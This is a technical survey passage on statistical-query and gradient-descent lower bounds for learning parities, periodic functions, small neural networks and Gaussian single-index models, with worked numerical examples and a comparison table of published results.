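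For k-sparse parities on d = 100 uniform bits and a tolerance of 0.01, the general bound gives:

| k | Number of parities N | Queries needed, Nτ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 870 million |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Parities are exactly uncorrelated, so ‖G‖ = 1 and the true requirement is at least twice as large. Even so, the bound is weak for small k. A kernel method needs 67.8 million samples to learn the 5-sparse parities to an error of 0.1, but the query bound rules out only algorithms that make fewer than about 7,500 queries.

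The query bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor if queries need only have mean square at most 1. A method based on an idea of Szörényi's divides the 5-sparse parities into groups of 2,000 and, for each group, queries the sum of its members divided by √2,000. This query has a correlation of 0.022 with each member and 0 with every other parity. With τ = 0.01, the answer is at least 0.012 for the group containing the target and at most 0.01 for the others. About 37,600 queries find the group, and 11 more find the parity by repeatedly halving the group. The method still has to evaluate all 75 million parities on each example, which the number of queries does not reflect.

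Kearns proved the first result of this kind, for all 2ᵈ parities. If the target is a random parity, the correct answer to any query has a variance of at most 2^(−d−2), so almost all parities give nearly the same answer. Blum and colleagues showed that decision trees are also hard to learn with statistical queries. A tree with d leaves can compute the parity of any log₂ d bits by checking them one after another. With d = 1,024, trees of this size can compute about 3.3 × 10²³ uncorrelated parities, and learning the trees at a tolerance of 0.01 takes at least 1.7 × 10¹⁹ queries.

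### The SQ dimension

Definitions of the SQ dimension vary in how large the pairwise correlations among the t targets may be. Kamath and colleagues allow 1/(2t), Szörényi allows 1/t, and Blum and colleagues originally allowed 1/t³. These choices change the results only by polynomial factors. We use 1/t below.

A small SQ dimension also guarantees that weak learning is possible under a known input distribution. If the dimension is t, the learner can build a list of targets from the class, adding a target only if its correlation with every target already listed is at most 1/(t + 1) in absolute value. The list has at most t members, since t + 1 such targets would make the SQ dimension at least t + 1. When no more can be added, every target in the class is either on the list or has a correlation above 1/(t + 1) in absolute value with some member. The learner can then find a member that correlates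 with the unknown target by querying each member's correlation with it, using a tolerance of 1/(3t + 3). The SQ dimension therefore determines, up to polynomial factors, how many queries weak learning takes.

### Gradients as queries

As shown earlier, the gradient of the squared loss is an average that doesn't depend on the labels, minus E[y∇f(x)], where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. Each entry of this second term is the correlation of the label with the derivative of the output with respect to one weight, so it becomes a correlational query when we divide it by a bound on that derivative. Training p weights for T steps therefore takes pT queries.

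Other losses can require general queries. With binary labels and a known input distribution, the decomposition above turns these into correlational queries, so the same lower bounds apply to losses such as the logistic loss. This can fail with real-valued labels. For example, the gradient of the absolute error |f(x) − y| depends on the sign of f(x) − y, which is not linear in y.

Counting each weight as a separate query makes the bound unnecessarily weak. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units and 100 inputs has 10,100 weights, so a single gradient contains more queries than the bound requires for the 5-sparse parities at τ = 0.01. Suppose instead that ∇f(x) has length at most R, and the oracle may change the whole gradient vector by a length of up to τ. By the norm calculation for kernels, the squared lengths of E[hᵢ∇f] add up to at most R²‖G‖ over the N targets. One gradient therefore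 rules out at most R²‖G‖/τ² targets, however many weights the network has. With R = 10 and τ = 0.01, learning the 20-sparse parities takes at least about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps.

### Gradient descent with Gaussian noise

An oracle that chooses its errors to mislead the learner is a harsh model of training. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, proved a similar bound for random errors. In their version of gradient descent, each step uses the population gradient plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every entry. Whenever ∇f(x) is longer than R, the algorithm shortens it to length R. For a random target from N uncorrelated ones with mean square 1, the probability of reaching an edge of γ within T steps is at most

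(R/2s)√(T/N) + 1/(2γN).

For correlated targets, N/‖G‖ replaces N. The bound holds for every architecture and every choice of initial weights that does not depend on the target.

With R = 10, s = 0.01 and a million steps, the chance of learning a random 20-sparse parity to an edge of 0.01 is at most about 0.002%. For 5-sparse parities, the formula gives a bound of about 58, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

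The proof compares training on the real labels with a second run in which every label is 0, as in the argument of Malach and colleagues about kernels that depend on the input distribution. At any given weights, the two gradients differ by E[hᵢ∇f]. The zero-label run does not depend on the target, so at each of its steps the squared length of this difference is at most R²/N on average over the targets. Once noise is added, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two gradients, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is at most R²/(2s²N) per step on average. Adding this up over T steps and applying Pinsker's inequality shows that the two runs can be made to end at the same weights except with probability (R/2s)√(T/N). The zero-label run's final predictor is independent of the target, so it has an edge of γ on at most a fraction 1/(2γN) of the targets.

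This argument refines earlier work. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) shows that gradient descent fails to learn random parities on d bits in fewer than 2^(d/10) steps if the learning rate and the range of the derivatives are at most 2^(d/10) and the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−d/10). *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* replaces the fixed limit on gradient length with the total length of the gradients along a run on random labels. For exact population gradients plus noise, its bound shrinks like N^(−1/4), compared with N^(−1/2) for Abbe and Boix-Adserà. It also covers batches of m examples, but sampling noise does not behave like the noise in these theorems, and 1/N becomes 1/N + 1/m. With 10,000 examples, the fourth root of this sum is at least 0.1 however large N is, so the bound is useful only for very large batches.

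### From a family to a single target

As with tangent kernels, symmetry can turn a hardness result for a family of targets into one for a single target. If we draw a fully connected network's first-layer weights independently from one symmetric distribution, learning one target is as hard as learning a random target from the family we get by reordering the input bits and flipping their signs.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this to describe which functions on the cube such networks can weakly learn with noisy gradients and polynomial resources. The target must correlate non-negligibly with some parity on either a bounded number of bits or all but a bounded number. Parities on nearly all the bits are learnable because there are few of them. On 100 bits, there are as many parities of size 97 as of size 3. Two-layer networks can learn every function that meets this condition, so extra depth does not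 enlarge the class.

One function they rule out depends only on the number of +1s in the input. It is 0 if that number is even, 1 if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if the remainder is 3. Reordering the bits does not change this function, so the symmetry used in earlier work gives only one target. Flipping the signs of unknown bits gives a large family of targets, and no fixed function of mean square 1 has an average squared correlation above 2^(−d) with the functions in that family.

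### Statistical dimension for general queries

The elimination argument also works for problems without labels and for queries that are not correlational, if we compare each possible data distribution with a common reference distribution. For a learning problem with binary labels, the reference could have the same inputs but random coin flips as labels. A query separates a distribution from the reference if its averages under the two differ by more than τ. If no query separates more than a fraction 1/t of a family from the reference, an algorithm needs at least t queries to tell whether its data come from the reference or from an unknown member of the family. The statistical dimension is, roughly, the largest t for which this condition holds for the family or some subset of it.

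*Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) extended SQ algorithms to general problems of this kind, including finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. It also introduced the VSTAT oracle, whose error resembles that of an estimate from t samples. When it estimates a probability p, its error is at most the larger of 1/t and √(p(1 − p)/t). With t = 10,000, the oracle estimates a probability of 0.0001 to within 0.0001, whereas the ordinary tolerance of 1/√t would be 0.01.

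In *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, Boix-Adserà studied an average-case dimension for random targets and gave an example of why its definition has to consider parts of a family. Half of the targets are parities, and the other half are functions that equal −1 on every input except one. The target is a parity half the time, and finding it in that case takes exponentially many queries. But the functions in the second half are almost identical, so the average squared correlation between two random targets is about ¼, which makes the problem look easy. Boix-Adserà proved that the average-case dimension determines the expected number of queries up to a logarithmic factor and a factor of 2 in the tolerance.

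### When kernel bounds and query bounds imply each other

For weak learning with squared loss and a known input distribution, lower bounds for fixed features and lower bounds for correlational queries imply each other, up to polynomial factors.

Suppose a CSQ algorithm with q queries achieves a correlation of at least τ with every target, after its predictor is rescaled to mean square 1. The all-zeros argument used for margin complexity then gives q + 1 fixed functions such that every target has a correlation of at least τ with at least one of them. Used as fixed features, these functions have an edge of at least τ²/2 on every target. So if no small set of fixed features has such an edge on every target in a class, the class is hard for CSQ algorithms too.

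Conversely, suppose p fixed features have an edge of at least γ on every target. As in the proof of the dimension bound, we can replace them with uncorrelated functions u₁, …, uₚ of mean square 1. The best predictor's edge is half the sum of their squared correlations with the target, so at least one uⱼ has a correlation of at least √(2γ/p) in absolute value. The learner can find it by querying all p functions. With 1,000 features and an edge of 0.1, the learner must be able to detect a correlation as small as 0.014.

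A large family of nearly uncorrelated targets is therefore hard to learn for both kernel methods and statistical-query algorithms. But the equivalence does not extend to sample sizes. The dimension bound limits a kernel method even if it uses its n examples exactly, while the query bound assumes that every average contains an error.

Strong learning is different because a query algorithm can use early answers to choose later queries. Consider again the hierarchical target

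y = (1/√5) Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ + ½x_S,

where S contains five of 100 uniform bits. Each bit in S has a correlation of 0.447 with the label, and every other bit has none. One hundred queries with a tolerance of 0.2 identify S, and the learner can then write down the exact target. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,700 examples are enough to answer all the queries with 99% probability. A kernel method with a million examples still has an average squared error of at least 0.247.

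The kernel bound can leave out the linear part of the target because knowing that part does not change a kernel's features. A bound for query algorithms has to include it, since the answers about the linear part reveal which parity to query next. An oracle that answered 0 to the first hundred queries would be wrong by 0.447 on five of them, well outside the tolerance.

An easy part of the target helps a learner find the unknown part only if it depends on that part. Szörényi considers targets that are true when x₁ or an unknown parity of the other bits is true. Every such target is true three quarters of the time, so a learner can do better than chance without making any queries. But any two targets have a correlation of exactly ½, and the easy part is the same for all of them. It therefore gives no information about the parity, and strong learning still takes exponentially many queries.

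Szörényi's measure for strong learning distinguishes these cases. It is the largest t for which a class contains t targets whose pairwise correlations all lie within 1/t of one another, with no correlation too close to 1. The measure is exponential in d for the targets with x₁. For the hierarchical targets, the correlation of two targets depends on how many bits their sets share. Fisher's inequality implies that at most 100 different sets of five bits can have the same overlap in every pair, so the measure is at most 100, although there are 75 million targets.

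Gradient descent is adaptive in the same sense. The queries in its first gradient are the features of the tangent kernel at initialization, but each update changes the weights in response to the answers, so the next gradient correlates the label with different functions. On the hierarchical target, the first gradient can contain strong correlations with the five relevant bits, and training then quickly departs from the zero-label run that the noisy-gradient bound relies on. This removes the obstacle to strong learning, but training can still fail because gradient descent can query only the network's derivatives at the weights it reaches. Proofs of successful learning, such as those of Damian and colleagues and of Glasgow, therefore have to track how the weights change during training.

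## Neural-network targets that are hard for statistical queries

Training the features helps when early correlations indicate which features to build next, as they do for the hierarchical targets. Small neural networks can compute many functions that lack this early signal. On these functions, gradient descent fails with every architecture unless it takes an enormous number of steps or uses extremely accurate gradients.

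### Parities as small networks

ReLU units can turn the sum of k bits into their parity, as they do in Daniely and Malach's network. For three bits with sum s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the exact formula is

x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + max(0, s + 3) − 2 max(0, s + 1) + 2 max(0, s − 1).

The right-hand side is a sawtooth in s. For k bits, it takes k ReLU units, with kinks at −k, −k + 2, …, k − 2.

A network with 20 hidden units on 100 uniform bits can therefore compute any of 5.4 × 10²⁰ parities. The query bound implies that finding the right one at a tolerance of 0.01 takes at least 5.4 × 10¹⁶ queries. The bound applies to every kind of statistical query because the labels are +1 or −1 and the learner knows the input distribution.

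Uniform bits are an unusual input distribution, though, and a parity changes sign whenever one of its bits flips. The hardness of parities therefore leaves open whether small networks are easy to learn on continuous inputs, such as Gaussian ones.

### Periodic functions of smooth inputs

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studied targets ψ(⟨u, x⟩), where ψ is a periodic function and u points in an unknown direction. For Gaussian inputs, the simplest case is the wave cos(2π⟨u, x⟩). If u is long, the correlation between this wave and another one, cos(2π⟨v, x⟩), is almost exactly

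e^(−2π²‖u−v‖²) + e^(−2π²‖u+v‖²).

When v is at distance 1 from u and far from −u, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A learner that tries to fit the target with another wave therefore gets almost the same loss for every v, except very close to u or −u. In a two-dimensional example, Shamir found that the loss has no bad local minima. Its only critical points are a maximum at zero and the two correct solutions, but almost everywhere else it is too flat for gradients to be useful.

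The same holds for any network the learner might train. If u has length 2r and a random direction, the gradient of the squared loss at any given weights varies with u by an amount exponentially small in the smaller of d and r². If each gradient contains a tiny error, such as rounding, training almost always ends at weights that do not depend on u. Shamir's theorem covers only methods that use approximate gradients of this loss, but a 2026 proof discussed later shows that ordinary SGD also fails on periodic targets. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the hardness to all polynomial-time algorithms under a cryptographic assumption.

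A ReLU or sigmoid network can produce a wave over a bounded range, but it needs more units the more often the wave oscillates. In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) used such waves to build hard targets of moderate size. Each target applies a wave to the sum of an unknown half of the d input coordinates. With sigmoid units of sharpness s (larger s means a steeper step), the network needs about s√d units, up to logarithmic factors. The coordinates can be independent draws from any log-concave distribution with variance 1, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on an interval.

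Two such targets are nearly uncorrelated because, even with the coordinates shared by their two sets fixed, the remaining coordinates of each set spread its sum over many periods of the wave. The shared coordinates therefore help little in predicting either output. Song and colleagues bound the correlation by a constant times 1/(s²d). Since this is only polynomially small, their theorem limits algorithms whose queries are about as accurate as averages over s²d samples. It also applies only to queries that change gradually with the label.

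In experiments with 50,000 training examples and 50 to 200 inputs, networks with up to four hidden layers did no better than the best constant predictor once s√d exceeded about 5.

### Networks that are exactly uncorrelated

Gradient descent with large batches can use far more accurate averages than Song and colleagues allow. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, covered this case with networks that have no correlation at all. Choose a set S of k coordinates, and give the network one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ patterns w of k signs:

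g_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w) σ(⟨w, x_S⟩/√k).

Here x_S contains the coordinates in S, and the output weight χ(w) is the product of the signs in w. For k = 2 and ReLU units, the sum is

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2 = √2 · sign(x₁x₂) · min(|x₁|, |x₂|),

which is a continuous relative of the parity x₁x₂.

Flipping the sign of one coordinate in S permutes the hidden units and negates all their output weights, so it turns g_S into −g_S. If S and T are different sets of the same size, some coordinate belongs to S but not to T, and flipping it negates g_S while leaving g_T unchanged. So the average of g_S g_T is zero under any input distribution that stays the same when any single coordinate changes sign. Every spherically symmetric distribution has this property, including the standard Gaussian.

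The functions must also be nonzero. This requires an even k with ReLU units, and it holds for any odd k of at least 3 with sigmoid units. With the opposite parity, the terms cancel. Goel and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the size of g_S shrinks at most exponentially in k, and therefore at most polynomially in the number of hidden units.

With k = 9 and 100 inputs, for example, networks of 512 sigmoid units give 1.9 trillion uncorrelated targets. When these targets are rescaled to mean square 1, a learner with tolerance 0.01 needs at least 190 million correlational queries. In general, for networks with m = 2ᵏ hidden units, a learner with fixed tolerance needs d^Ω(log m) queries, which exceeds any polynomial in d when m grows polynomially in d.

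Goel and colleagues also prove a version for classification, in which each label is randomly +1 or −1 and its mean is the network's output passed through an odd function such as tanh. Because the labels are binary, the same lower bound covers all statistical queries. It holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

In the experiment, an overparameterised network trained on 6,000 examples of targets with 14 inputs and k = 7 reached almost zero training error, but its test error stayed high. This shows that these targets are hard to learn in practice, but it does not test the theorem. There are only 3,432 sets of seven coordinates, so at the accuracy of 6,000 samples, the theorem's lower bound on the number of queries is less than one.

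### Hiding a network in a plane

The construction above takes 2ᵏ hidden units to remove all correlation with polynomials of degree below k. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, achieved this with only 2k units, whose weight vectors all lie in one plane. For even k, one can space the weight vectors evenly around a circle and alternate the signs of the output weights. Rotating the plane by the angle between neighbouring weight vectors then reverses the sign of the function. Polynomials of degree below k vary too slowly around the circle to correlate with a function with this symmetry.

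The learner must find the plane. Two random planes in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, and the correlation between the corresponding targets is on the order of the overlap raised to the k-th power. With eight hidden units (k = 4) in 10,000 dimensions, the correlations are of order 10⁻⁸. The complexity of learning with correlational queries is therefore d^Ω(m) for m hidden units, compared with d^Ω(log m) for Goel and colleagues' networks.

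Output weights of both signs are essential to this hardness. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm for networks with all-positive output weights that runs in polynomial time for up to about √(log d) hidden units. It estimates E[y(xxᵀ − I)], which for Gaussian inputs equals the average Hessian that Damian and colleagues used. A hidden unit with weight vector w adds a positive multiple of wwᵀ to this matrix, so the contributions cannot cancel as they do when the signs alternate, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues identify the relevant subspace.

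*Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the first algorithm that learns networks with output weights of either sign in polynomial time for any constant number of hidden units. The lower bound implies that, for correlational algorithms, the degree of the polynomial must grow with the number of units.

### The loophole in noiseless labels

The last two lower bounds, except for the classification version, cover only correlational queries. A learner that can make other kinds of queries about exact, real-valued labels may need very few. In the earlier example, a learner identified one of 100 million polynomials in 27 queries. Vempala and Wilmes prove a general version for any finite class in which any two different targets agree on a random input with probability zero. The learner assigns the targets evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, writing v_f for the number of target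 f, and asks for the average of a function that equals v_f whenever y = f(x). The answer is the true target's number to within τ, which leaves only a fraction of order τ of the candidates.

The 1.9 trillion sigmoid networks satisfy this condition, because two different analytic functions agree only on a set of probability zero. A learner could identify the target in 41 queries by repeatedly halving the list of candidates, whereas it would need at least 190 million correlational queries. But for the halving queries, the learner would have to compare every label with every candidate at unlimited precision, so Vempala and Wilmes consider a model that allows such queries far too general.

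Other non-correlational queries are natural. Suppose y is the product of ℓ unknown Gaussian coordinates. The label has no correlation with any function of fewer than ℓ coordinates, but y²xᵢ² averages 3 if xᵢ is in the product and 1 otherwise. Estimating this average for each coordinate therefore reveals the target, although it takes a number of samples exponential in ℓ. Gradient descent on the squared loss cannot query these averages directly, because its gradients are linear in y.

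Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed the loophole for networks with two hidden layers by adapting parities to Gaussian inputs. The signs of Gaussian coordinates are uniform random bits, but a ReLU network with moderate weights can only approximate a sign, because its output cannot jump at zero. Their networks therefore output roughly the parity of the signs when every coordinate is far enough from zero, and 0 otherwise. If the approximation fails only within 0.001 of zero, about 8% of inputs in 100 dimensions have at least one coordinate where it fails.

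An efficient learner for these networks would also learn parities. Given a string of bits and its parity label, one can attach a random Gaussian magnitude to each bit and compute the network's output from the magnitudes and the label, without knowing which parity produced the label. Since parities are hard for all statistical queries, the networks are too. The halving trick does not work on these networks because any two of them agree on a substantial fraction of inputs.

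An earlier version of this technique, by Daniely and Vardi, added two hidden layers to the network for the original Boolean function. Chen and colleagues add only one. A parity can be computed with one hidden layer, so the resulting network has two. Their theorem rules out reaching a squared loss of 1/poly(d), so it concerns strong learning. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can reach this loss if a certain lattice problem used in cryptography is hard. They leave open whether polynomial-time algorithms can learn all networks with one hidden layer.

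### A single ReLU with noisy labels

A single ReLU neuron is easy to learn from exact labels. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) showed that it becomes hard to learn if the labels can differ arbitrarily from the neuron's output. In this agnostic setting, the learner must find a predictor whose correlation with the labels is at most ε below that of the best single ReLU.

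The proof uses an agnostic learner for one ReLU to learn a larger network. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1, and their average at each input is tanh of the output of one of the hard networks in a plane. The labels correlate with the sum of the hidden units, so they must correlate with at least one unit, and the other units act as noise. The agnostic learner finds a predictor that correlates with the labels about as well as that unit does. Repeating this on the unexplained part of the labels and combining the predictors eventually learns the whole network. Because the labels are binary, learning the network is hard for all statistical queries, so agnostically learning one ReLU must be hard as well.

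This noise is systematic and depends on the input. Independent noise with mean zero would leave every correlation with the label unchanged.

The table states the bounds as their authors do, with d for the input dimension. Unless it says otherwise, the inputs are Gaussian.

| Result | Targets | Queries covered | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Periodic function of ⟨u, x⟩, with u of length 2r | Gradients of the squared loss, with error ε = exp(−Ω(min{d, r²})) | After p/ε steps, the output is independent of u with probability at least 1 − p |
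| Song and colleagues | O(s√d log(λsd)) sigmoid units; any log-concave inputs | Queries that change with the label at a rate of at most λ, with the accuracy of Ω(s²d) samples | 2^Ω(d)/(λs²) queries |
| Goel and colleagues, regression | One hidden layer of m units | Correlational | d^Ω(log m) queries at tolerance d^(−Ω(log m)) |
| Goel and colleagues, classification | The same, with random ±1 labels | All | d^Ω(log m) queries at tolerance d^(−Ω(log m)) |
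| Diakonikolas and colleagues | One hidden layer of k ReLU units | Correlational | Accuracy d^(−Ω(k)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers, polynomial size | All | d^ω(1) queries (more than any polynomial) or negligible tolerance |
| Goel, Gollakota and Klivans | One ReLU with arbitrary label noise | All | Tolerance below d^(−(1/ε)^b) or more than 2^(d^c)·ε queries, for some b and c between 0 and ½ |

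### Architectures with built-in symmetry

Engineers often build known symmetries into a network. A convolutional network, for example, treats every position in an image alike. Building in symmetries reduces the number of possible targets, but by at most a factor of g for a symmetry group with g elements.

Adding up the 100 rotated copies of a 20-sparse parity on 100 bits arranged in a circle gives a function that does not change when the bits rotate. A convolutional network can compute this function by applying the same 20 ReLU units at every position and summing the outputs. Sums built from parities that are not rotations of each other have no terms in common, so they are uncorrelated. There are at least 5.4 × 10¹⁸ such targets. When they are rescaled to mean square 1, learning them at a tolerance of 0.01 takes at least 5.4 × 10¹⁴ correlational queries.

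Larger symmetry groups can make the problem easy. If the target must stay the same under every reordering of the bits, only one sum of parities remains for each size from 0 to 100, which makes 101 in all.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

Shamir's wave suggests that gradient descent can fail on hard targets for reasons other than poor local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result for tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. These networks combine their inputs along a tree, and each node computes a function that is linear in each of its inputs separately. They can compute any Boolean formula that uses each variable once, including every parity, so the class is hard for statistical queries.

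The theorem applies to every target that the model can represent, including the hard ones. It establishes that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Even without the norm condition, there is a path from any imperfect solution to one with lower loss along which the loss never increases.

Such a path can be extremely flat at the start. For the parity of all d bits, Furman and colleagues examine a saddle point at which the model, like the null predictor, gives both answers equal weight on every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(d/2+1). With d = 100, halving r divides this limit by 2⁵¹. They do not prove that training reaches this saddle point, and the theorem does not carry over to ReLU networks, which can have bad local minima.

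### Hard targets and typical targets

All these lower bounds concern the hardest targets in a class, and several of the constructions depend on exact cancellation. In the plane construction, for example, if we multiply each output weight by its own random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the contributions to the average Hessian no longer cancel. The Hessian then almost surely has rank 2 and reveals the hidden plane. Damian and colleagues assumed a Hessian of this kind when they proved that a network can find the relevant directions from about d² samples.

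More generally, the 2023 paper *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* notes that the earlier hardness results for specific input distributions do not hold for non-degenerate weights or under smoothed analysis, which adds small random perturbations to the weights. Song and colleagues show that their bound holds under some perturbations, but only ones that barely change the wave.

Targets can also be hard without careful design. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) shows that the statistical-query complexity of learning a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth. This complexity exceeds every polynomial in d only if the depth grows faster than log d.

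A simple target can still be hard to learn if the inputs can be arbitrary. Shamir also considered a fixed target that sums several ReLU units with linearly independent weight vectors and clips the sum to lie between 0 and 1. A suitable linear transformation of the inputs turns this target into any other of the same form. The fixed target is therefore as hard as the hardest target of that form for any algorithm unaffected by such transformations, such as gradient descent after standardising the covariance of the inputs. Under an assumption about random logical formulas, no such algorithm can learn the target in polynomial time under every input distribution if the number of units grows with d. Shamir concludes that explaining why training succeeds in practice requires assumptions about the inputs and the target together.

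## How cost grows with dimension for kernels, online SGD and query algorithms

Single-index targets on Gaussian inputs are a good basis for comparing methods, because theorists have worked out how many samples each method needs to learn the same target. A useful example is the fourth Hermite polynomial,

y = h₄(⟨u, x⟩), with h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24,

where u is an unknown direction in d = 1,000 dimensions. By the dimension bound, a kernel method needs about d⁴/24 samples to learn this family of targets, or 42 billion. An exhaustive search over directions would need only on the order of d samples. Gradient descent and query algorithms fall in between. Their cost depends largely on whether they use the labels as they are or first apply a function to them.

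### Why a random start gives a weak gradient

Suppose online SGD trains a single hidden unit g(⟨w, x⟩), where w has length 1 and the learner already knows the link function g. Let m = ⟨u, w⟩ be the overlap between the unit's direction and the true one. Apart from a constant, the correlation between the unit and the label is

α₁²m + α₂²m² + α₃²m³ + …,

where the αs are the Hermite coefficients of g. The part of the gradient that points towards u is proportional to the derivative of this sum with respect to m. A random start has an overlap of only about 1/√d, so the first nonzero term dominates. Its degree k is the information exponent of the target. The ReLU function has information exponent 1, z² and |z| have 2, and hₖ has k.

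The useful part of the gradient is therefore of order m^(k−1). For h₄ in 1,000 dimensions, m starts at about 0.03 and the useful part is 4m³, or about 0.0001. The gradient from a single example has length of order √d, which is about 32 here, and almost all of it is noise.

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, show how this determines the number of samples. A step of size η raises m by about ηm^(k−1). The noise also makes w longer, and rescaling w to length 1 shrinks m by a fraction of about η²d/2. The overlap grows only if η is below about m^(k−2)/d, so one step can add at most about m^(2k−3)/d. For k of at least 3, doubling the overlap then takes about

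d/m^(2k−4)

steps. At m = 1/√d this is d^(k−1). For k = 4, the next doubling takes only a sixteenth as long, so most of the samples go into the first small improvement.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples this algorithm needs when it starts from a random direction with positive overlap. For k of at least 3 and suitably small steps, the overlap stays near zero if the number of samples is much smaller than d^(k−1) and approaches 1 if it is much larger than d^(k−1) log² d. For k = 2, these thresholds are d log d and d log² d, and for k = 1 both are d. Their algorithm rescales the weights after every step, but Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove a similar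 lower bound for unmodified SGD.

### Smoothing and the limit for correlational queries

Online SGD does not make the best possible use of correlational queries. Damian, Nichani and colleagues replaced the loss at w with its average over nearby directions, which they obtained by adding λz to w and rescaling, where z is a random unit vector orthogonal to w. For h₄ and a large λ, the correlation with the label becomes roughly the average of (m + λs)⁴/λ⁴, where s = ⟨u, z⟩ is of order 1/√d. Its derivative with respect to m is

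(4m³ + 12mλ²/d)/λ⁴.

At the start, where m² is about 1/d, the second term is 3λ² times as large as the first. Up to constants, smoothing also divides the noise by λ⁴, as long as λ is at most d^(1/4). The useful part of the gradient therefore gains a factor of about 3λ² relative to the noise. In 1,000 dimensions, the largest allowed λ is about 5.6, which gives a gain of about 95.

With this λ, the number of samples falls from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors. For h₄, it falls from a billion to a million. In experiments with k = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, Damian and colleagues measured growth rates close to d^(k/2).

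No correlational algorithm can improve much on this rate. Two targets with random directions have a correlation of about d^(−k/2). Take a family whose pairwise correlations are all at most ε, and suppose a query correlates by more than τ with r of its members. Adding up those members, with suitable signs, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

rτ ≤ √(r + r²ε), so r ≤ 1/(τ² − ε) if τ² > ε.

If τ² is at least 2ε, an answer of 0 rules out at most 1/ε targets, or about d^(k/2), while the family can be larger than any polynomial in d. A learner that makes polynomially many queries therefore needs a τ² of about ε or less. Larger families contain some pairs of directions with an overlap of about √(log N/d) instead of 1/√d, which adds a logarithm to the bound. For q queries and a loss below ½, Damian and colleagues show that τ must be at most of order

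(log(qd)/d)^(k/4).

Replacing τ with the sampling error 1/√n turns this into a requirement for about (d/log(qd))^(k/2) samples. The logarithm matters at moderate dimensions. For h₄ and a million queries, it lowers the bound from a million samples to about 2,300, ignoring constants.

### Applying a function to the labels

A general query can square the label before averaging. For the target h₄ and any unit vector v, a direct calculation gives

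E[y²⟨v, x⟩²] = 1 + 8⟨u, v⟩².

This average is 9 along u and 1 in every direction orthogonal to u, so u is the top eigenvector of the matrix E[y²xxᵀ]. The squared label therefore has information exponent 2, although the label has exponent 4. Thresholding the label also works, because h₄(z) exceeds 0.62 only if |z| is above 2.4, so examples with labels above 0.62 have unusually large variance along u. Chen and Meka used thresholds of this kind in an earlier algorithm that learns polynomials from about d samples.

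*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent obtainable by applying a function to the labels. Equivalently, k* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of hₖ(⟨u, x⟩) over examples with label y is nonzero for some range of y.

Every polynomial link has a generative exponent of 1 or 2. It is 2 exactly when the polynomial is even, because u and −u then produce the same labels, and no function of the label can correlate with ⟨u, x⟩. The information exponent can be much larger than the generative exponent. For example, if the label is ξ⟨u, x⟩, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, the average label is zero at every input, so the information exponent is infinite. But the average squared label is proportional to ⟨u, x⟩², and the generative exponent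 is 2.

For other links, no transformation of the label lowers the exponent to 2 or below. One example is z²e^(−z²), which has generative exponent 4. Each positive value below its maximum comes from two values of |z|, one below 1 and one above. Their contributions to the average of z² − 1 for a given label cancel, so no function of the label has a degree-2 part.

For polynomially many general queries, the 2024 paper proves a lower bound of order d^(k*/2) samples, without logarithmic factors, again treating query accuracy as sampling error. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that needs on the order of max(d, d^(k*/2)) samples. The algorithm applies the best function to the labels, combines the examples into a matrix or vector that points towards u, and then refines the estimate. Exhaustive search needs only about d samples, which is fewer than these efficient algorithms need when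 k* is above 2. Smooth links exist for every k*.

The generative exponent can understate the difficulty when labels are very noisy. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can create large statistical-to-computational gaps for even link functions such as h₄, although their generative exponent is only 2.

### How gradient descent can transform the labels

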